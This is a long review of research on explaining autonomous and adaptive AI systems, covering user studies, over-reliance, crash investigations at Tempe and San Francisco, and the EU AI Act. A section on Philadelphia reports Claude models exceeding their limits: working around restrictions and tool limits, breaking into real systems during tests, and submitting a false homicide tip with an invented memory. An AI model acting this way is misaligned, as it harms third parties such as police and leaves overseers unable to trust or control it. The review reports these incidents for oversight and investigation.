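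The car's uncertainty often meets that test. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and others in which adding uncertainty to a display that already showed an agent's reasoning raised correct rejection of its advice by another 14%, but correct use by only 2%. In another study they cite, showing uncertainty improved takeovers from automation but increased workload. Several other experiments found that more transparent displays did not increase workload, so the effect on workload may depend on the design.

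Some researchers doubt that busy people can evaluate an AI system in real time. The National Academies cite an argument that in demanding military work, the information needed to do so has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing. Drivers could learn in advance what the car's few urgent messages mean, even without a briefing before every journey. Similarly, the players in the coin game read a full explanation of the rules first and then needed only one word.

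The display can give the full reason later. In a 2018 study that Bairy and colleagues cite, an explanation given 14 seconds after a takeover request improved drivers' awareness of the situation. The delay also leaves time to compute slower explanations, such as the counterfactual searches for a bike-sharing system, which took more than half a minute each. Urgent messages should always appear in the same place, as they did in the game, so the driver doesn't have to search for them.

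### Adapting to the individual

People differ so much in what they want that no single setting will suit everyone. In Hamid and colleagues' experiment, the more participants had trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective assistant compared with the one that always spoke (correlation 0.79). Participants with less trust wanted confirmation that the car had noticed things. Prior trust and expertise were also associated with higher ratings in a simulated driving study of 232 people (*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, 2025).

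The simplest answer is to let passengers choose how much they hear, as one participant in the virtual-reality study suggested. A system could also adapt its explanations automatically, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, cite research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently improve understanding more than fixed ones. Interactive explanations sometimes helped people understand but took longer and left them less satisfied. In their own experiment with 200 people, those who chose their own questions came to understand a model better than those who received every answer in one report. However, the software did not have to guess what people needed, because they chose the questions themselves.

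A system that adapts by itself needs a signal to learn from, and the easiest to collect is whether people like its explanations. Mindlin and colleagues warn that without objective measures of understanding, developers may end up making a system more likeable. Suppose a car brakes hard and could display either "Braked for a pedestrian" or "Braked late because the camera detected the pedestrian late". Both are true, but passengers would probably rate the shorter, more comforting message higher. Software that learns from these ratings could eventually stop showing the message that reveals a fault. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) raises the related question of whether passengers benefit from explanations specific enough to expose a car's errors.

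Adapting to trust carries a similar risk. People who trust the car most are happiest with silence, so a system that follows their preferences would tell them the least, although they may be the most likely to rely on it too much. As a safeguard, preferences could control the length, timing and format of messages but not whether the car reports a fault. Developers could also reward the software when passengers correctly predict what the car will do next, since flattering messages can raise ratings more easily than they can improve these predictions.

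## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Passengers may prefer a message that hides a fault, so their approval is a poor test of whether an explanation has helped them. An explanation can have four different effects. People may like it, understand the system better, rely on the system more selectively, or do their own task better. Researchers measure each effect differently:

| Outcome | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
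|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of ease, usefulness or confidence, often from 1 to 5 | Whether people have understood anything |
| Understanding | Questions about the system, such as what it will do next | Whether people can use what they know at work |
| Appropriate reliance | How much right advice people follow and how much wrong advice they reject | Whether people would have done better alone |
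| Task performance | Correct decisions, repaired faults or time taken | Whether the explanation helped, or only the system's advice |

For a system that acts by itself, following its advice means letting it continue, and rejecting it means taking over.

To find out whether the explanation or the advice made the difference, researchers need a second group that gets the same advice without an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the advice and the explanation within a single decision by revealing them in stages.

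Most papers on explanation measure none of these outcomes. The newest estimate, from *Position*, is that 11% of explanation papers at machine-learning conferences include a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower share, 0.7%. They searched 18,254 papers for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", checked the remaining 253 by hand, and found 128 that had tested an explanation with people. The true share is probably much higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. In explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counted 55 papers with a user study out of 238, or 23%.

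The tests that exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which at best measures whether they liked it.

### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured liking and understanding in the same experiment. The experiment used *Ms. Pacman*, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Eating an energy pill briefly lets the player eat the ghosts.

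The researchers trained four agents with different rewards. One earned reward for dots, one for energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. No human player would have that goal, but a developer who had made a mistake in the reward would need an explanation to reveal a goal like that.

The researchers showed 100 people, recruited online, moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and then rated the method from 1 to 5:

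| What the explanation shows | Correct goal | Rated ease of finding the goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| A heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

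Only the video let participants identify each of the four goals clearly more often than chance. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent that tried to die, whose goal participants identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus signs. With the heat map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for each goal, the network relied on different parts of the screen from those people considered important.

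The two methods that showed the likely future probably did better because a goal becomes visible only over time. If Ms. Pacman moves left, she may be heading for a dot, an energy pill or a ghost, or escaping from a ghost. A few seconds of video narrow down the possibilities. Even then, participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one about as often as they identified it correctly, because the two agents play similarly.

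Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they had understood. They rated the next-action description almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between most of the ratings and accuracy among individual participants.

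The video's success is hard to interpret because no group watched the agent play without an explanation. The video was a recording of the agent playing, so an ordinary recording of the current game might have worked just as well. Towers had also helped to develop the two most accurate methods. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and there were only four questions per method.

Real systems are harder to interpret in some ways. A cloud controller balances response time against cost, so its developer needs to know how much weight each goal gets in practice. Choosing one goal from four would not tell them that. The developer has usually written the reward, though the agent may not have learned what they intended. The low scores probably apply to real systems better than the ranking of the methods does. If people cannot tell an agent trained to survive from one trained to die,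 they are unlikely to notice a subtler mistake in a reward.

### A dashboard for software engineers

Metzger, Laufer and colleagues tested people closer to the intended users in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. They gave 54 software engineers the XRL-DINE dashboard, which splits an adaptive system's expected reward by type and marks noteworthy decisions. Most were students or researchers, and 11% worked in industry.

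Each participant answered eight multiple-choice questions about a simulated web application. The questions were of three kinds:

- why the system was in its present state (80% correct)
- why it had chosen one action over another, and how certain the choice was (72%)
- which goals it was pursuing (77%)

The researchers withheld the reward function, so participants had to work out the goals from the dashboard. They answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% expected from guessing, and took 77 seconds per question on average. A third answered all eight questions correctly. Only 22 of the 54 participants had correctly answered the control questions about the instructions, and those 22 scored 82%.

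This version of the study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argued that a comparison would be unfair because engineers without the dashboard could only guess. That may be true of questions about the policy's internal preferences, but an engineer with an ordinary log of requests, servers and rewards might have answered some of the others, so 21% is probably too low a baseline. The 2024 journal version split 73 software engineers into a group with XRL-DINE and a group without it.

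The questions also tested whether people could read the dashboard, not whether they could find or repair a fault. An engineer must be able to read the dashboard before debugging with it, but might read every chart correctly and still not notice that the weight on running costs is wrong.

Participants' opinions were mostly favourable. Of their answers about usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% negative. Of their answers about ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative, and almost a third of participants had trouble learning to operate the dashboard. These questions came from the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire for estimating whether people will adopt a tool.

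Ratings are worth collecting because they help show whether people will accept an explanation. Engineers who find a dashboard confusing will stop opening it, however accurate it is. The reward forecast in the *Ms. Pacman* study could fail this way, because participants found it the hardest to understand. Designers can also use complaints to identify which chart needs redrawing.

But ratings cannot replace a test of understanding. People will keep using an explanation they like, so if they misunderstand it, it may do more harm than one they ignore. Collecting ratings and test answers from the same people, as both studies did, at least shows when the two don't match.

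### Who benefits, and at which moment

An average can also hide the people an explanation doesn't help. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues looked for these people with a finer measure of understanding. Their 69 participants, none with a background in AI, watched an agent play an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe and predicted its next move 17 times. Half saw the original explanations, and the rest saw a version redesigned to suit a wider range of people.

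Researchers usually mark such predictions right or wrong. But if an agent considers two moves almost equally good, someone who picks the second has understood nearly everything. The study therefore measured the size of each error:

prediction error = | score of the agent's move − score of the predicted move |

A move's score is the agent's estimated chance of winning after that move minus its estimated chance of losing, in percentage points. If the agent's move scores 40, a participant who predicted a move that scores 38 has an error of 2, and one who predicted a move that scores 5 has an error of 35. Right-or-wrong marking would count both predictions as equally wrong.

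This measure showed a visible difference between the two versions of the explanations on six of the 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference on only one.

Much of the difference came from a new display in the redesigned version, which accurately listed the top five moves the agent had considered on its previous turn. Over a third of the people who saw it commented that it was useful. It helped on three of the six predictions, when the game was continuing much as before. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date, but participants still chose from it. They made this mistake significantly more often than people who had never seen the list.

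The effects also depended on how people approach technology. The researchers compared participants who had at least three of five traits, such as avoiding risk with technology or gathering a lot of information before acting, with those who had fewer. The redesign made predictions worse on one move and better on another, in both cases only for the first group. Women's errors were smaller than men's with both versions.

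These patterns suggest that designers should check results for different kinds of users, but the evidence for each pattern is weak. Each version had about 35 participants, and splitting them by traits made the groups even smaller. With 17 predictions to compare, some differences would appear by chance.

### Agreeing more or judging better

Explanations can make people do better without improving their judgement. Suppose a system's advice is right with probability *p*. People follow a share *F* of the right advice and reject a share *R* of the wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions is

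*pF* + (1 − *p*)*R*

If advice is right 75% of the time, and people follow 80% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice, they are correct 70% of the time. If an explanation makes them agree more often, so that they follow 90% of the right advice but reject only 30% of the wrong advice, they are correct 75% of the time, even though they catch fewer errors.

This gain depends on the system's advice staying accurate. If the system's surroundings change and its advice is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in agreement lowers the share of correct decisions from 56% to 54%. For an adaptive system, designers who see only the overall score from an experiment could therefore choose an explanation that becomes harmful later. The overall score also counts all errors equally, although one missed collision can do more harm than many needless takeovers.

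*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in an experiment with four kinds of advice. Appropriate reliance, the study's combined score for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice. Adding explanations in words raised it to 63.9%, and also adding separate advice for each type of input raised it to 66.9%. But for each percentage point people gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 of a point in rejecting wrong advice. They would have lost a full point if they had agreed with the AI more often without judging its advice any better.

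Other experiments have found similar results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and others with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the AI's confidence scores. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a 2024 study by Si and others found that explanations from ChatGPT lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong.

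The content of an explanation may matter less than its presence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports a study in which even meaningless numbers presented as an explanation led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. Some researchers now give one group of participants a random or empty explanation, much as medical trials use a placebo.

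Over-reliance has causes other than explanations. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice stopped almost all admissions by participants that they did not know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. People can also rely on AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which people kept rejecting correct predictions despite having explanations for them.

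### The average effect on performance

The best recent summary of effects on performance is a meta-analysis of 33 studies that Haag (2026) reports in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It expresses each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

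People who received AI advice with explanations did much better than people who had no AI, with an effect of 0.52. They did only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, with an effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the example, the explanations would add less than one percentage point.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a poor method of assigning people to groups. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones, and the effect of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the average from 0.09 to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant.

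The type of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations that score or highlight input features had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these figures were too uncertain to rank the types.

Haag concludes that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task. This may be right, but a simpler interpretation also seems possible, which is that explanations usually give a small benefit, rather than large gains in some cases and large losses in others. After Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 comparisons with unexplained advice, the rest averaged 0.10 and varied little more than they would by chance.

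The analysis covers classification tasks in which people choose between answers with an AI's advice. It leaves out studies that asked people to predict what a model would do, as well as tasks such as supervising a vehicle or debugging a policy. Explanations might matter more for supervising and debugging, because a developer needs some idea of a fault's cause to repair it, whereas someone classifying pictures can often judge the picture directly.

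### Heat maps at a factory

Experiments with people doing their own jobs are uncommon. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that earlier work typically recruited laypeople or used tasks much simpler than real ones. They tested all the available workers on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. In a copy of a real task there, each worker had 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 products for defects, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison. Everyone saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each.

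| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faulty and faultless cases, so nobody can score well by approving everything. Both groups scored higher on this measure with heat maps. The factory workers followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones, and they were no slower, at about five seconds per picture. The radiologists also followed more correct predictions but overruled fewer wrong ones, so their gain came from agreeing more often.

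A likely reason is that a factory worker can check a heat map at a glance. If it highlights a component that matches the one in the reference picture, the AI is probably wrong. A shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous, and highlighting it may make it look more like a lesion.

The factory result is strong evidence that an explanation can help people at work, and the effect was far larger than Haag's average. But the AI only scored pictures and did not act or change during the experiment. One short session also cannot show whether workers would still check the heat maps after six months. The closest equivalent for the ferry would be a trial with its regular operators over a season, including at least one software update.

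### Designs that reduce over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence themselves, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the system's. Others help people judge how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of how certain it is. The factory heat maps arguably did both, since they pointed workers to evidence they could check.

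Comparison can help too. The side-by-side demonstrations that Solomon and colleagues tested countered people's assumption that an agent always improves after feedback.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. People in that research were also more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations disagreed, but the two explanations together could mislead people when both were wrong.

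On the ferry's bridge, a display could show the message "slowing for sailing boat" next to the camera picture and the radar echo. An operator who saw a buoy in the picture would have reason to doubt the message. But if the display also drew a box labelled "sailing boat" around the buoy, the operator might take the box as confirmation of the message, even though both would come from the same mistaken classification.

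## Can records from the system explain an accident?

An operator has seconds to decide whether to believe a label like "sailing boat", but accident investigators have months to go through everything the system recorded. How much they learn depends on what the records contain, who holds them, and whether anybody reads them.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out the last seconds from the car's own data. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these moments:

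| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere | Drove on |
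| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Detected an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | The operator took the wheel |

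Uber had designed the software to predict an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane. The changing labels mattered because, whenever a label changed, the software ignored the positions recorded before the change. It had no goal for unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. After each new label, the software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as an object that had only just appeared.

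Another rule delayed the braking. If preventing a crash required braking harder or more abruptly than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the car travelled nearly 19 metres and the operator got no alert. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

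The car's speed fell by about four miles an hour before the alarm sounded. The data include a plan, made 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. With only speed and braking records, investigators could have wrongly concluded that the car was reacting to the woman.

Investigators worked out why the car acted so late by reading the logs alongside the design rules, without needing an explanation method. They relied heavily on Uber for both the logs and the rules. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the software. Uber also supplied the data summary and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. Volvo's built-in recorders confirmed the car's movements but held no separate record of what Uber's software had detected.

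The logs don't show why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing elsewhere. That explains the wrong path prediction better than the wrong label, since the software could predict such a crossing if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian. An explanation method might have helped, for example by testing whether the label changed when the bicycle was removed from the sensor data.

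Records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. According to the tablet's log, she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds. The phone was out of the camera's view, but records that police obtained from streaming services showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

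The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her video.

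Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Investigators could not learn from the car's logs why Uber had chosen this arrangement. They got the reasons from the companies, which had worried that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands.

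### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had responded, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi had detected the collision but had wrongly identified it as a side impact. The software therefore tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph, when the taxi should have stayed where it was. A camera on the left of the taxi captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. As in the crash Winikoff imagined, a sensible rule produced a terrible result because an earlier component had supplied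 the wrong label.

The taxi's records were good enough to explain the second movement, but regulators had trouble learning that it had happened. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise's representatives planned to show the full video without describing the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the second movement and that it had learned of the movement from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

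Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

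Uber and Cruise both held detailed records of their crashes. The NTSB could ask Uber for a playback because it already knew which seconds mattered. A regulator who has heard only that a taxi hit somebody and stopped has no reason to ask for records of the next few seconds.

### Philadelphia, 2026

Language-model agents can do harm without a collision to alert investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took during tests and internal work. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool.

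On July 18, 2026, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the page contained no description of the killer.

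ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's files, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it may also have made the tip less likely to be noticed.

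The instructions explain much of what happened. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. It is less clear why the model invented a memory. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that Claude appears to have "only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though further analysis may change this view. That explanation fits the task, but a transcript can't prove it, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

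Anthropic had already found that a developer can have transcripts without knowing what they contain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them, but it missed a set of transcripts that turned out to include the fourth, from January.

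The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 17 years to review that many. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic discovered the false tip 19 days after publishing this result. A search for break-ins could easily miss a polite message on a public form, so these figures do not measure how many lesser incidents remain undiscovered.

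### What a dedicated recorder would add

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They argued that investigators would need such a record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without one.

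In 2021, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for specifying and measuring what information a system makes available. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For investigators, the levels progress from recording what the system received and did to recording its decisions and the reasons for them. The standard does not set the level a product must reach.

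Data storage for automated driving is much narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane by themselves, requires a log of events such as these:

- the system switching on or off
- a request for the driver to take over, or the driver overriding the system
- the start of an emergency manoeuvre or of a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a safe stop
- a detected collision or a serious failure

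Each entry in the log has a date and time, accurate to one second, and where relevant a reason, such as how the driver switched the system off. The log must hold at least 2,500 entries, enough for about six months of use. It mainly helps establish whether the person or the system was driving.

Neither Uber's car nor Cruise's taxi had to carry this log, but one can ask what each proposal would have contributed to the three cases:

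| Proposal | Why did Uber's software never identify a pedestrian? | Would regulators have learned that Cruise's taxi moved again? | Would anybody have noticed the false tip sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box | Only if it stored enough to rerun the classifier | Yes, if they could read it themselves | No |
| IEEE 7001, upper levels for investigators | Perhaps, if the recorded reasons were faithful | Yes, if they could read it themselves | No |
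| Log under UN Regulation No. 157 | No | Probably, from a collision followed by another manoeuvre | No |

In the San Francisco accident, even the simplest log would have recorded the collision and the manoeuvre after it on separate lines, giving officials a reason to ask what had happened in between. In the Tempe accident, it would have added almost nothing, because the operator touched the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and a clock accurate to one second could not have distinguished the two events.

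Winfield and Jirotka's recorder would mostly have duplicated the data Uber already had. Its advantage would have been independence from Uber, if investigators could read its data without the company's tools. A crash could destroy the recorder or cut its power, so it would need protection that an ordinary log file does not have.

How long a recorder keeps its data also matters. The Volvo modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, enough to cover the whole Tempe timeline. But the operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on her previous lap. That look is part of the evidence that she was habitually inattentive, and a short recording would not have included it.

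None of the three would have revealed the false tip sooner, because Anthropic already had a record. A crash recorder saves its data after an event such as a sudden change in speed, but for the agent, submitting the form counted as a successful step in its task. Somebody has to decide beforehand which successful actions deserve attention, and a list that included sending a message to a public authority would probably have been enough here.

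### Rerunning a system that has changed

Records become much more useful when investigators can rerun the system on them. Uber partly did this when it recreated the Tempe crash in a simulator, using software from September 2018, about six months newer than the car's. The NTSB reports that the newer version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

This is fairly good evidence that Uber had fixed the problem, though Uber ran the test itself. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because several things had changed at once. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer waited a second before braking. To find out which change mattered most, Uber would have had to test each one separately in the version from the night of the crash.

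In its September assessment, Anthropic did something closer to this. The models in the four break-ins had been told that they were in a simulation, so they may have attacked because they thought no real systems were at risk. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Unless the edits failed to convince it, the false belief can't fully explain that model's attack.

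Such tests need an unchanged copy of the system, as did the reruns of Debrief's simulated pilot. A language model's output is also partly random, so one rerun with a different result proves little. Rerunning the Philadelphia case would require putting a copy of the police page as it was in July on a test server, so that the model did not send the police more false tips. Investigators could then repeat the task 100 times with the original instructions and 100 times with a ban on submitting forms.

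If a system learns in use, the version involved in an accident may have existed for only a few hours. An autonomous ferry that updates its steering policy after every crossing would have to save a copy each time. At 100 megabytes per copy and 20 crossings a day, this would come to about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video and radar data would take up far more space, so an operator might save every policy but keep the full sensor data only for crossings with an incident. The operator would again have to recognise the incident before deleting the data.

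### Who can use the evidence

An explanation that satisfies an investigator may be of little use to a victim. US law bars people suing for damages from using an NTSB accident report as evidence. The agency's task is to improve safety, and it states that it does not assign fault or blame. Its regulations do allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports, which present data without drawing conclusions about the cause. A family's lawyer could therefore show a court the timeline of the car's labels, but would need an expert to argue what caused the crash.

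No civil court did this for Tempe, because Uber settled with the dead woman's relatives within two weeks. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had found failures by both the operator and the company, but only the operator was convicted, so a good account of causes does not determine who will be held responsible.

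Victims who do go to court usually need data that the company holds, often in a format that only its own software can display. Companies have some good reasons to limit access, since raw recordings can contain trade secrets and pictures of passers-by. A court can let an independent expert examine the data in confidence, but the expert would still need a working viewer and a description of the design. An expert who did not know the rule about discarded positions, for example, would see the labels in the Tempe log as harmless flickering.

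People affected by an online agent may not know there is anything to ask about. The model left the name and contact fields on the police form empty, so the police could not have traced the tip to Anthropic. If the tip had identified its sender as an automated test and included an address for questions, anyone who opened it could have found out in July what had happened.

Anthropic told the government agencies involved about its findings in October but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent outsiders from checking the company's account. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

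There is some evidence that giving outsiders access improves a company's own search. While gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found the transcripts its first scan had missed.

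## What do laws and standards require, and can a changing system comply?

Anthropic chose to share transcripts with an outside evaluator. Another company might refuse, but a law can require it to provide records and explanations. Adaptive systems change after approval, which makes product law difficult to apply to them because it is usually written for products that are approved once and then stay the same.

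### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" and says they "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). Because of the word "may", a model that never changes also counts. Most duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which form two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and keeping road traffic safe. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI used as a safety component in these products is often high-risk.

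The EU AI Act divides duties between *providers*, who put a system on the market, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. In the European Commission's online edition, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that help deployers interpret the system's output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.

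None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The articles set goals without saying how to test them. These tests would be reasonable evidence:

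| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | An outsider reconstructs a staged incident from the logs | Mostly, if the logs identify the software version and somebody has kept it |
| Information for deployers | Deployers who have read only the instructions interpret sample outputs correctly | Yes for known limits, but an update can make the instructions wrong |
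| Human oversight | In a trial with planted errors, overseers step in at the right moments | Such trials are possible, but explanations have improved people's decisions only slightly on average |

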